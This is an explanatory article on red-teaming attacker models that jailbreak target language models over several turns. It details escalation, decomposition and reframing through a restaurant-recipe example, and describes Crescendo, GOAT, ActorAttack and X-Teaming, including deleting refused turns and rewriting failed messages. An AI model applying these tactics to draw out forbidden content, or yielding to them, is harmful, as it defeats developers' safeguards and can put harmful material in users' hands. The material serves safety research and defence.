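# Attacker models that escalate harmful requests gradually across conversation turns

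## What is an attacker model that escalates gradually?

An attacker model is a language model prompted or trained to lead another language model, the target, toward a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. Attacker models are used in red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before other people do. An attacker model that escalates gradually opens with harmless messages and moves toward the goal in steps that each look small. If the target model ends up producing something its developer trained it not to produce, security researchers call this a jailbreak. Developers of chat assistants run such attackers against their own models, partly to measure how easily the models can be jailbroken and partly to collect conversations for safety training.

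### Refusal training

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further to answer acceptable requests and decline harmful ones.

Traditionally, a model either complies or refuses, based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this practice at OpenAI and shows where it fails. In one test, OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for exactly the same information. The refusal therefore depended heavily on the wording, which an attacker can change at will.

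For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to grading the reply. Each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. A helpful but clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, and a safe but useless one gets little. Yuan and colleagues report better safety on requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. But the scores still apply to one reply at a time, and it is not obvious that they would detect harmful content assembled from individually acceptable replies.

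Developers have three main methods for this kind of training, and they use the same three to build attackers.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. The developer collects requests x, each with an example reply y, and adjusts the model to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply more probable given the request and the tokens before it. Training minimizes −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns. To teach refusal, the developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to a larger set of ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. That figure doesn't cover conversations that become toxic gradually.

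In preference training, a person or another model compares two whole replies to the same request and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model toward the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses the shift away from rejected replies, since supervised fine-tuning shows a model only what to write, not what to avoid. In the best-known version of preference training, the developer first trains a reward model to predict the human judgments, then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

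In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, with no example reply to imitate. A scorer gives each attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer, or it may be a reward model, which is why preference training and reinforcement learning overlap. The weakness is that the model learns to get high scores, which only approximate what the developer wants. An attacker model can learn the same way, with a reward for each harmful reply it draws out.

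*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and a form of preference training. The goals were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small targeted edits can correct. No method achieved all three, so developers cannot simply rely on the refusal that any of them produces.

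### The three roles and the loop

An automated attack has three participants. The attacker model knows the harmful goal and writes the messages. The target model is the one under attack, and it sees only the conversation. The judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, knows the goal and decides whether the target has fulfilled it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, formalize the process with these roles; a slimmer version, close to the notation of Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, is enough here. Write G for the goal, A for the attacker, M for the target, J for the judge and Hₜ for the conversation after turn t. At each turn:

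1. The attacker reads the goal and the history and writes a message: qₜ = A(G, Hₜ₋₁).
2. The target reads the history and the message and replies: rₜ = M(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ).
3. The message and the reply join the history: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (qₜ, rₜ).
4. The judge scores the result: sₜ = J(Hₜ, G).

The loop ends in success as soon as sₜ reaches a threshold τ, and in failure if it hasn't by turn N, the turn budget. Many attackers also take the earlier scores as input when they write the next message.

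G appears in the first and fourth lines but not in the second. The attacker and the judge have G from the start, while the target has to infer it from the conversation, as does any safety filter in a real product. The judge in this loop is a fallible measuring instrument, and its verdicts are weak evidence of what a filter could have caught at the time.

The stopping rule tends to make failed attacks longer than successful ones. *PsychoPass* (2026) collected 7,525 automated attack conversations with a budget of eight turns. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed one ran for all eight because only the turn limit could end it. A naive detector trained on those records could score very well just by counting turns.

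Researchers usually take G from a published list so that different attacks aim at the same goals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. The behaviors are based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. *HarmBench* reserves 410 of them for testing and forbids developers of attacks and defenses to tune on those. Its main measure is the attack success rate. For a multi-turn attack, this is the share of goals that the judge counts as reached within a stated limit on turns and attempts. Studies of multi-turn attacks often use a subset of 159 goals, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2026.

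### Escalation, decomposition and reframing

For example, a restaurant might run a chatbot assistant for its cooks with one standing instruction never to reveal the recipe for the house walnut sauce. The attacker wants that recipe, including quantities and method, but the assistant refuses when asked for it directly. The attacker gets five turns, and the judge scores the conversation so far from 0 to 1, where 1 means the assistant has revealed the full recipe.

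On the first turn, the attacker asks how cooks traditionally thicken nut sauces, and the assistant gives a short history (score 0). On the second, the attacker asks what diners tend to say about the house version, and the assistant replies that they call it smoky, sharp and a little sweet (0.1). The attacker is escalating gradually by moving from nut sauces in general to this particular sauce, using questions that a head chef would consider harmless.

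On the third turn, the attacker asks which allergens the sauce contains. A restaurant should answer that question, so the assistant lists walnut, mustard and celery. The attacker now has three of the ingredients (0.3). This is decomposition, because the attacker gets part of the recipe by asking a question that looks harmless.

The fourth message moves too fast. The attacker asks for the quantities, and the assistant refuses. The score stays at 0.3.

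On the fifth turn, the attacker asks for the same quantities but says someone in the storeroom has to set out the ingredients for forty portions in the order the cook will need them. This is reframing, which means keeping the same goal but giving a different purpose for it. The assistant writes the list, including items it had not named before, and explains what to do with each. The judge gives a score of 1, which marks the attack as successful. If the attacker had been limited to four turns, the attack would have been recorded as a failure.

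Attackers can easily combine the three moves, but each places different demands on a defense. In pure escalation, the final request is itself harmful, and the earlier turns make it look like a natural continuation. In pure decomposition, no single request is harmful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model splits the task X into parts X₁ to Xₙ, the target answers each part, and the attacker uses the collected answers to solve the original task. The attacker doesn't need to trick the target, because each part is an ordinary question. A judge that reads only the latest reply can therefore miss the attack, which is why J takes the whole history in the loop above.

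A harmful task can be split into just a few parts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used GPT-4o to split 253 harmful tasks for agents (models that act through software tools) into three to nine subtasks each, with an average of six. Three separate guard models then checked whether each subtask looked harmless when shown without its parent task or neighboring subtasks.

Reframing a harmful request can work without a long conversation. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both complied in the first round with the same harmful request, presented as graduate-level research. *ADVERSA* included only 15 attack conversations, so it illustrates the tactic but doesn't measure how often it works.

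These distinctions vary across the literature. Li and colleagues classify decomposition within one session as "dialogue escalation", alongside a group of attacks that reshape the context of a request, which is roughly reframing. They also allow a single method to have several labels, which seems right because attackers in practice combine these techniques freely.

### From test questions to Crescendo

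The idea of using one language model to test another predates ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Until then people had written such tests by hand, which is expensive and limits their number and variety. Perez and colleagues had a second copy of Gopher write half a million questions for the chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive answers. The classifier flagged the answers to 18,444 questions, or 3.7%.

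They then trained the questioner with reinforcement learning to improve it. Its questions drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but they lost most of their variety. Of those questions, 78% contained the word "invisible" because the questioner kept repeating one hypothetical that worked.

Most of their tests were single questions. Toward the end of the study, they had the two models take turns in dialogues of up to eight messages each, and under every adversarial method the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on. This 2022 setup already had the roles and the loop, but the attacker's instructions asked for provocation in general, not for planned steps toward one specific goal.

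Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan named this pattern Crescendo in their April 2024 paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker begins with an innocuous question related to the goal, then keeps asking for a little more, each time referring to what the target has just written. Much of the incriminating material therefore comes from the target, while the user's messages stay bland. The paper compares Crescendo with an earlier multi-turn attack, Contextual Interaction Attack, which writes all its turns in advance.

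The researchers first carried out Crescendo by hand, then automated it with a tool named Crescendomation. GPT-4 acted as the attacker, with instructions that described the pattern and included some successful examples. It wrote each message using the target's last reply, its own earlier questions, summaries of the answers and the judge's scores. If the target refused, the tool deleted the refused message from the target's history, so the target continued with no record of having refused. The message stayed in the attacker's history, marked as refused. The tool allowed ten rounds and ten such deletions per run, and ten independent runs per task.

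On 50 harmful tasks from an older list, AdvBench, the results were these:

| Target | Average share of successful runs | Tasks reached in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 82.6% | 100% |

One column gives the average success rate and the other gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded at least once, so the larger figure is incomplete on its own. Against GPT-4, the rival method with the highest average was PAIR, in which a model keeps rewriting a single prompt, at 40.0%. Crescendo's lead is smaller when counting tasks with at least one success, where the best rival, which fills the prompt with about a hundred examples of harmful compliance, reached 86%. On 100 goals drawn from HarmBench, Crescendo averaged 63.2% and succeeded at least once on 91%.

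These numbers are from 2024 and describe models that their makers have since replaced, so they don't directly measure current ones. Researchers still use the method, though. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes Crescendo as one of its three standard attackers, and all 7,525 conversations in *PsychoPass* are Crescendo runs. The attacker in *PsychoPass* was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It succeeded in 48% of its runs against gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model, and in about 80% against the two weakest targets.

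### Why a developer wants an artificial opponent

Cost is the plainest reason. Skilled human red teamers are scarce and paid by the hour, and an eight-billion-parameter attacker runs on modest hardware.

Automated attacks can be produced in larger numbers than human ones because they cost less. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early human effort at Anthropic that produced 38,961 attacks, a large collection for its time. In the same year, Perez and colleagues automatically generated more than ten times as many test questions, though a single question is much smaller than a sustained attempt by a person. Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual red teaming cannot cover the range of unusual situations that will arise in deployment.

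Attacker models also make tests repeatable. A developer can run the same attacker, with the same goals and budget, against last month's model and this month's, and compare the success rates. The conversations will differ because the attacker and the target both choose their words partly at random, so researchers repeat each attack. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* allows 20 attempts per goal. Attacker models can also refuse to write an attack, since they have usually had refusal training too. In *ADVERSA*, the attacker declined to write three of its messages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look somewhat more resistant than it was.

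An attacker model is also useful for training in a way that a fixed list of harmful prompts is not, because each message in a multi-turn attack depends on the target's previous reply. A conversation recorded against one model therefore fits another only loosely. In 2024, Russinovich and colleagues proposed that developers run the automated attacker across many tasks and use the resulting conversations in safety training.

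## Why does a model refuse a request and then comply several turns later?

In the restaurant example, the assistant refused to give the quantities on the fourth turn and wrote them all out on the fifth. The attacker wanted the same information both times. There are four common explanations for this kind of reversal:

- The earlier messages and replies change how the model interprets the next message, so a request that it would refuse on its own looks like an ordinary continuation.
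- The model, or a filter around it, assesses each message separately, and each one looks harmless.
- Safety training consisted mostly of single messages, so the refusals don't carry over to long conversations.
- Replies are partly random, so an attacker with ten turns simply has ten chances.

All four could be partly true, but they call for different training data.

### Escalating versus asking again

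Li and colleagues tested whether gradual escalation works only because it gives the attacker more chances. They used four target models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public list. In the first condition, the attacker asked directly, once. In the second, it repeated the request after each refusal, slightly reworded, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third, it used Foot-in-the-Door, an escalation method that starts with safe related topics and moves to more sensitive ones over at most ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as success.

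| Target | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Escalated | Ceiling for ten fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repetition added two to six percentage points, and escalation added far more. Li and colleagues conclude that how an attacker organizes its intent across turns matters more than the number of queries.

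The last column is calculated rather than measured, and it suggests some caution. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-4o, with p = 0.12 and n = 10, this is 72%, almost exactly the success rate of escalation. The repeated requests in the experiment weren't independent, because every refusal stayed in the conversation and may have made the next refusal more likely. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a request within one conversation doesn't work, but it doesn't test making the request in ten separate conversations.

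Real retries succeed less often than the formula's ceiling because the formula treats every goal as equally difficult. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran prewritten multi-turn attacks against several models, up to ten times each, without changing the scripts between tries. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an older set of scripts built from templates succeeded 7.0% of the time on a single try and 33.6% of the time within ten, compared with the formula's ceiling of 52%. *MultiBreak*'s own, stronger scripts went from 68.2% to 93.8% on the same model.

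Based on these numbers, I think fresh attempts account for a substantial part of the success of multi-turn attacks, and escalation adds something further.

 The size of each share remains open until someone runs ten fresh direct requests and one escalating conversation on the same goals.

The chance of success also varies between turns within a conversation, because attacks on easy goals tend to succeed early and the later turns go mostly to difficult ones. In the *PsychoPass* collection of Crescendo runs, 69.6% of all attacks succeeded, but only 21.9% of those that lasted at least six turns did. These rates imply that roughly one success in eight came on the sixth turn or later.

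### Does the order of the questions matter?

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the number of turns and varied only the order and level of the questions. The attacker asked a series of preparatory questions, each with a malice level from an existing dataset, and then one of 50 harmful target questions. The levels rose steadily, stayed low, or came in random order.

| Target | Rising | Low throughout | Random order |
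|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Asking questions in rising order of harm clearly beat the alternatives only on Llama 3, where it led by 17 questions out of 50. It led by two questions on Qwen2, three on Gemma and four on ChatGLM, and tied with the best alternative on the other three models, although Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest on all seven. On the two Vicuna models, a run of harmless questions worked just as well as escalation, so harmless context alone seems to have been enough there.

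A follow-up kept the final malice level and the number of steps (four) fixed and varied only the size of each step. Equal steps had the highest average success rate, at 90%. But on Llama 3, swapping the last two steps of one schedule changed the final success rate from 96% to 20%. With 50 questions per condition, such a large effect from a small change makes any fine-grained rule about pacing hard to trust.

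The evidence for planning is more consistent. Three attackers each had seven turns and the same number of retries against GPT-4o. The one that followed a single fixed plan succeeded on 54% of goals, the one that chose among several plans by their scores succeeded on 64%, and the one that reasoned over the whole conversation succeeded on 82%. The order was the same on the other three targets, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, where success rose from 27% to 47%. The number of turns can't explain these differences, although the two stronger attackers also had more plans to draw on.

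### What changes inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of context in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They studied Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the representations behind harmful replies so that the model cannot finish them.

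The researchers first trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a token's representation whether the token belongs to a harmful reply. They trained it on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one request and one reply, and it classified over 99% of held-out examples correctly. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had carried out by hand, and kept the final harmful reply word for word while changing what came before it.

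The probe usually classified much more of the reply as harmful when the context included only the last user message than when it included the full conversation. Adding one earlier turn accounted for most of the drop in all but one of the five cases. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the share classified as harmful rose sharply. The model represented the same reply differently depending on what came before it.

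Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two tests on the role of the model's own earlier replies. In the first, they pasted the entire history into a single user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The probe's results were nearly identical. In the second, they blocked the model from using its earlier replies while it processed the final reply. In some conversations the harmful share rose, which means the earlier replies had been making the content look more benign. In others it barely changed, so the user's messages were probably the main reason the content looked benign.

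It made almost no difference whether the target model or the attacker wrote the incriminating material. This weakens one popular explanation of Crescendo, that the model complies because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Getting the target to write the material still helps the attacker, who then doesn't have to know or write it.

The study covered only five conversations, and the attack succeeded in all of them. Without failed attacks for comparison, it can't show that a benign-looking representation separates compliance from refusal. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so it may partly have detected some other difference between those and long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

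Still, the results count against the simplest version of the local-judgment explanation, in which the model considers only the latest message, because the conversation history did affect its responses. The model apparently uses that history much more to identify what the user is talking about than to infer the user's goal.

By contrast, filters that score one message at a time do not take the rest of the conversation into account. In *PsychoPass*, a content-based safety classifier given only the opening turns did no better than chance at predicting which attacks would succeed. Measures of how the conversation moved between topics did somewhat better. With all conversations cut to six turns, they scored 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every conversation in that test was an attack, so the results provide little evidence about telling attacks from ordinary chats.

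### The same attack in one message

If these attacks work because they are gradual, putting one into a single message should make it fail. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks by human red teamers. They removed the target's replies and combined the user's messages into one prompt, using three fixed layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and code.

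| Target | Original conversation | Range across the three layouts | Best layout for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The headline gain of 17.5 points, on GPT-4o, comes from the last column, where the single-message attack gets three tries and the original conversation gets one. The gain is therefore partly due to retries. When each layout is compared separately, the single-message attack did better than the original conversation in six of twelve comparisons and worse in six. Under a stricter standard that counts only replies with the maximum harm score, it did worse in ten of twelve.

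The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because Ha and colleagues replayed them unchanged against new targets. Someone also had to hold each conversation before it could be condensed. Some tactics, such as asking the model to continue from its own refusal, did need several turns.

Even so, a condensed attack that works about as well as the original is hard to reconcile with several of the explanations. The single prompts were on average 60% shorter than the conversations, so the length of the context can't be essential. A step-by-step series of agreements can't be essential either, because the model never agreed to anything before it saw the whole list. The condensed prompts keep the surrounding material that makes the harmful request look like part of something else. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a pasted history has nearly the same effect as a real one.

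Song and colleagues present evidence for the opposite conclusion. They compared single-message attacks with scripts of two to six turns and found that the scripts' advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

This comparison favors the longer attacks in at least two ways. Song and colleagues chose their multi-turn scripts because the scripts had already succeeded against a set of models, while a different attack generator wrote the single messages. They also picked out the categories with the lowest single-message results, where almost any other attack would look good. Ha and colleagues compared two versions of the same attack, so theirs is the better test of whether separate turns matter, though it doesn't show what an adaptive attacker gains from them.

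The condensed attacks also complicate the explanation from training data. Circuit breakers seem to fit that explanation, since their training examples were single exchanges and 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still got through. But if training on single messages protected a model against single messages in general, the condensed attacks should have failed. Models seem to refuse short, direct requests more reliably than long, indirect ones, however many messages the indirect ones take up.

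### What each explanation implies for training data

If context changes how the model interprets a request, a defense needs to train the model on whole conversations that teach it to refuse at the right point. The training also needs harmless conversations with similar openings, because an assistant trained only on the storeroom attack might learn to refuse any cook who mentions the storeroom. With little extra work, a developer could add a single-message version of each attack, since a model that learned to refuse only the multi-turn form might miss it.

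If the model complies because it judges each turn separately, the way training conversations are labeled matters more than their length. A conversation that is harmful only in combination needs one label for the whole rather than a score for each reply, whether it is used to train the model or a filter. Ha and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 57% to 59% of the versions condensed into one message, so condensing them helped the classifier only a little.

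Even if the cause is a shortage of multi-turn training examples, the results on planning suggest that adding a fixed collection of recorded attack conversations probably wouldn't be enough. An attacker that adapts will reach conversations that the collection doesn't contain, so the data would have to come from attackers that respond to the current model.

Repeated attempts are the hardest to defend against through training. Suppose training halves the chance that a single attack succeeds, from 20% to 10%. An attacker with ten independent tries would still succeed at least once 65% of the time, down from 89%. The training data would need many different attacks with the same goal, including the rare ones that succeed, and the developer would have to measure the attacker's success over many tries to see whether the training had helped.

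## How does a prompted attacker model plan and adapt a conversation?

A prompted attacker is a ready-made language model that gets its goal and methods from written instructions, without extra training for the job. A developer changes the attack by rewriting the instructions.

In *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM (2024) gave attacker models very little instruction. Four models attacked copies of themselves, with 100 harmful questions as goals and five turns or attempts for each. GPT-3.5 scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the average of each attack's highest score.

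| Tactic | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question once | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Open with the question, then keep talking | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Open with something else | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |
| Open with something else, five candidate messages per turn | 1.46 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 3.12 |
| Five single messages, each in a fresh conversation | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 2.54 |

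On three of the four models, hiding the goal at the start worked better than stating it. Writing five candidate messages per turn and keeping the one that drew the most harmful reply helped on all four, though it takes up to 25 messages instead of five. In the last row, the attacker read the replies to its earlier attempts, but the target started afresh each time. This beat the ordinary hidden-goal conversation on two of the models, so retries account for some of the success here too.

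Most of these scores are close to 1, which means the attacks mostly failed. The failures were partly due to the attacker models. Mixtral, which had the least safety training of the four, was the strongest attacker against every target, and Llama 2 13B was the weakest on average. GOAT, ActorAttack and X-Teaming also rely on instructions, but they give the attacker much more structure.

### GOAT: reasoning before each message

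*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Generative Offensive Agent Tester. To keep the attacker model from refusing, GOAT uses a general-purpose model trained to help with borderline requests whether or not they are safe. Its training included no examples of red teaming, so its attack methods came entirely from its instructions, which described seven known strategies, each with a name, a definition and an example.

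The seven strategies fall into three groups. Some are meant to control how the target's reply begins or which phrases it may use, some mix the harmful request with harmless ones, and some put it in a fictional setting. The attacker can use one strategy or combine several, and adding an eighth only requires writing another description.

Before each message, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about how far the conversation has come, and a choice of strategy. Against the kitchen assistant, it might write that the assistant listed the allergens but refused the quantities, that it still lacks the amounts and method, and that it will use a fictional setting. It might then ask for a scene in which a cook makes the sauce. The target sees only the message, while the attacker keeps its notes and can return to them on later turns.

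GOAT's attacker writes a plan only for its next message. The judge evaluates the conversation only after it ends and counts it as a success if any reply was unsafe, so the attacker has to assess its own progress until then.

GOAT achieved 97% of the 100 JailbreakBench goals at least once against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, with at most five turns per conversation and ten conversations per goal. Pavlova and colleagues also rebuilt Crescendo using the same helpful model that GOAT uses as its attacker, and GOAT did better. Sharing a model makes the comparison fairer, but the five-turn limit probably lowers Crescendo's success rate more, since its inventors gave it ten rounds.

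### ActorAttack: a script written in advance

ActorAttack plans the whole conversation before sending anything. The method, called ActorBreaker in the current version of *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), is based on the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which everything exists in a network of actors that can be people or things. The attacker looks for actors connected with the harmful goal and approaches the goal through one of them.

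There are six types of actor. For the secret walnut sauce, examples might be the chef who invented it (creation), the cook who makes it (execution), the waiter who describes it to guests (distribution), the critic who reviews it (reception), the walnut supplier (facilitation) and the food inspector (regulation). A question about any of them would sound natural in a restaurant.

The attack then runs as follows:

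1. The attacker fills in the six types for the goal at hand and picks an actor.
2. It writes a chain of topics that leads from the actor to the goal.
3. It writes the questions one by one and answers each of them itself, guessing what the target would say. Ren and colleagues call this self-talk.
4. Optionally, it revises the script during the real conversation. If the target doesn't know the answer, the attacker drops the script and starts another. If the target refuses, the attacker rewords the question more mildly.

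In the notation of the attack loop, self-talk replaces the target's reply rₜ with the attacker's own guess, r̂ₜ = A(G, Hₜ₋₁, qₜ). This works only if the guess is close enough for the next question to make sense. Ren and colleagues expect it will be, because language models are trained on similar data. The attacker can then use one script against many targets. But the attack can't adapt without the optional fourth step.

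ActorAttack was tested with GPT-4o as the attacker, three actors per goal and at most five questions per script. It succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 60% against o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In the same comparison, Crescendo succeeded on 62% and 14%. Across all six targets, ActorAttack averaged 77.7% and Crescendo 49.3%.

Against GPT-4o, the success rate of attacks limited to one type of actor ranged from 32% (regulation) to 52% (distribution), compared with 84.5% in the main test. The main test allowed three tries per goal, which probably explains part of the gap.

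Li and colleagues tried to measure the effects of actor variety and what they call the reasoning chain separately on three targets. Increasing the number of actors from one to five raised the success rate, with smaller gains from the last few. Removing the reasoning chain while keeping three actors lowered the rate substantially, and they conclude that the chain contributes more than the variety of actors. However, they describe the setup as removing self-talk, which is a separate step from the chain of topics in ActorAttack, so it is unclear which step's removal caused the drop.

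### X-Teaming: a planner, an attacker, a verifier and an optimizer

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divide the work among four roles:

- The planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans for each goal. A plan has a persona, a setting, an overall approach and a list of steps from a neutral topic to the goal. The system picks ten plans at random and tries them one after another.
- The attacker, Qwen 2.5 32B, writes each message from the current step, the conversation so far and the earlier scores.
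- The verifier, also GPT-4o, scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance) and explains the score. Only a 5 counts as success.
- The optimizer, again Qwen, rewrites a message when the score falls. It uses TextGrad, a method in which a model's written criticism plays the part that a numerical gradient plays in ordinary training.

Suppose the planner has written a four-step plan for the walnut sauce. The persona is a new purchasing clerk at the restaurant, and the conversation may last seven turns. The scores are invented.

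| Turn | Step | The attacker asks about | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | How nut sauces thicken | 2 | The plan advances |
| 2 | 2 | Allergens in the house sauce | 3 | The plan advances |
| 3 | 3 | The quantities for one batch | 1 | The score has fallen, so the optimizer rewrites the message |
| 4 | 3 again | How many walnuts to order per batch | 3 | The score has recovered, so the plan advances |
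| 5 | 4 | A shopping list for forty portions | 4 | The plan has run out, so the planner adds a step |
| 6 | 5 (new) | Errors in the clerk's notes on the method | 5 | The attack succeeds |

The rewritten message on turn 4 counts as one of the seven turns. Once it works, the system records that exchange in the attack history and leaves out the refusal on turn 3, much as Crescendo's tool deleted refused messages. On turn 5, the planner may add steps but must keep the persona, the setting and the earlier steps unchanged. With a limit of five turns, this conversation would have failed and the attacker would have moved to its next plan.

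The plan advances when v ≥ v₀ or k = 4, where v is the best score so far on the current step, v₀ is the score with which the previous step ended (0 at the start), and k is the number of rewrites of the current message. If four rewrites fail to reach v₀, the plan moves on with the best attempt, and that lower score becomes v₀ for the next step.

The rule calls the optimizer only when the score falls, so the optimizer helps when a target has begun to cooperate and then stops. A low score alone doesn't trigger it. If the target refused every message from the start, the scores would be 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the plan would advance through all its steps without a rewrite.

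X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench test goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Rahman and colleagues compare the GPT-4o result with ActorAttack's 84.5%, but ActorAttack could send only 15 messages per goal (three scripts of five questions), while X-Teaming could send 70 (ten plans of seven turns). X-Teaming rarely needed all 70. Its successful attacks on GPT-4o took 1.6 plans on average, and the last conversation averaged 4.3 turns.

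GPT-4o, the verifier that guides the attack, also decides whether it succeeded. Because the attacker keeps trying until GPT-4o gives a score of 5, some of the recorded successes will be GPT-4o's mistakes. Its verdicts agreed 84.5% of the time with HarmBench's own classifier and 69% of the time with Llama Guard 3.

### How much do more plans and more turns help?

Rahman and colleagues varied the budget one setting at a time against a single target. The target was a Llama 3 8B model with extra safety training on SafeMTData, a set of conversations made with ActorAttack.

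| What varied | What stayed fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 7 turns, no optimizer | 70.7% with 10 plans, 97.6% with 40, no gain at 50 |
| Number of turns | 10 plans, no optimizer | 19.5% with 2 turns, 92.7% with 8, 87.8% with 10 |
| Rewrites per message | 10 plans, 7 turns | 70.7% with none, 92.7% with 1, 97.6% with 2, 90.2% with 3 or 4 |

Allowing two rewrites per message helped the attacker as much as adding thirty plans. The low figure for two turns is unsurprising because a plan that starts from a neutral topic has hardly begun by then. It doesn't measure how well an attack designed for two turns would work.

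The success rate also fell slightly when the turn limit rose from eight to ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest context dilution, in which a long history becomes harder for both the attacker and the target to handle. That could explain why the extra turns add little, but it doesn't easily explain a decline. The conversation stops as soon as the attack succeeds, and in the published algorithm the turn limit only determines when an unsuccessful conversation ends. A goal reached on turn six therefore counts as a success under either limit. The higher limit could only really lower the success rate by changing the first eight turns, for example by leading the planner to write slower plans.

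The decline is more likely due to chance. All the percentages in the table fit a set of 41 goals, so the decline would be from 38 successful goals to 36. At a success rate near 90%, the standard error for 41 goals is about five percentage points, as large as the decline. Rahman and colleagues also report two results, 90.2% and 95.1%, for the same target with ten plans, seven turns and four rewrites. These also differ by two goals. The dip after two rewrites is only slightly larger, at three goals.

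The large effects are more reliable, and they mean that readers can tell little about an attack's strength from its name unless they also know the settings. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming for comparison, but it runs ActorAttack with one actor instead of three, and Crescendo with five turns and one deletion instead of ten of each. Success rates from those runs aren't comparable with the original ones.

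### Four ways of organizing an attack

Li and colleagues sort multi-turn attacks into four types by how the attacker organizes its harmful intent. In dialogue escalation, earlier messages set up later ones. In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal and chooses or revises its approach. In branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer another. In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

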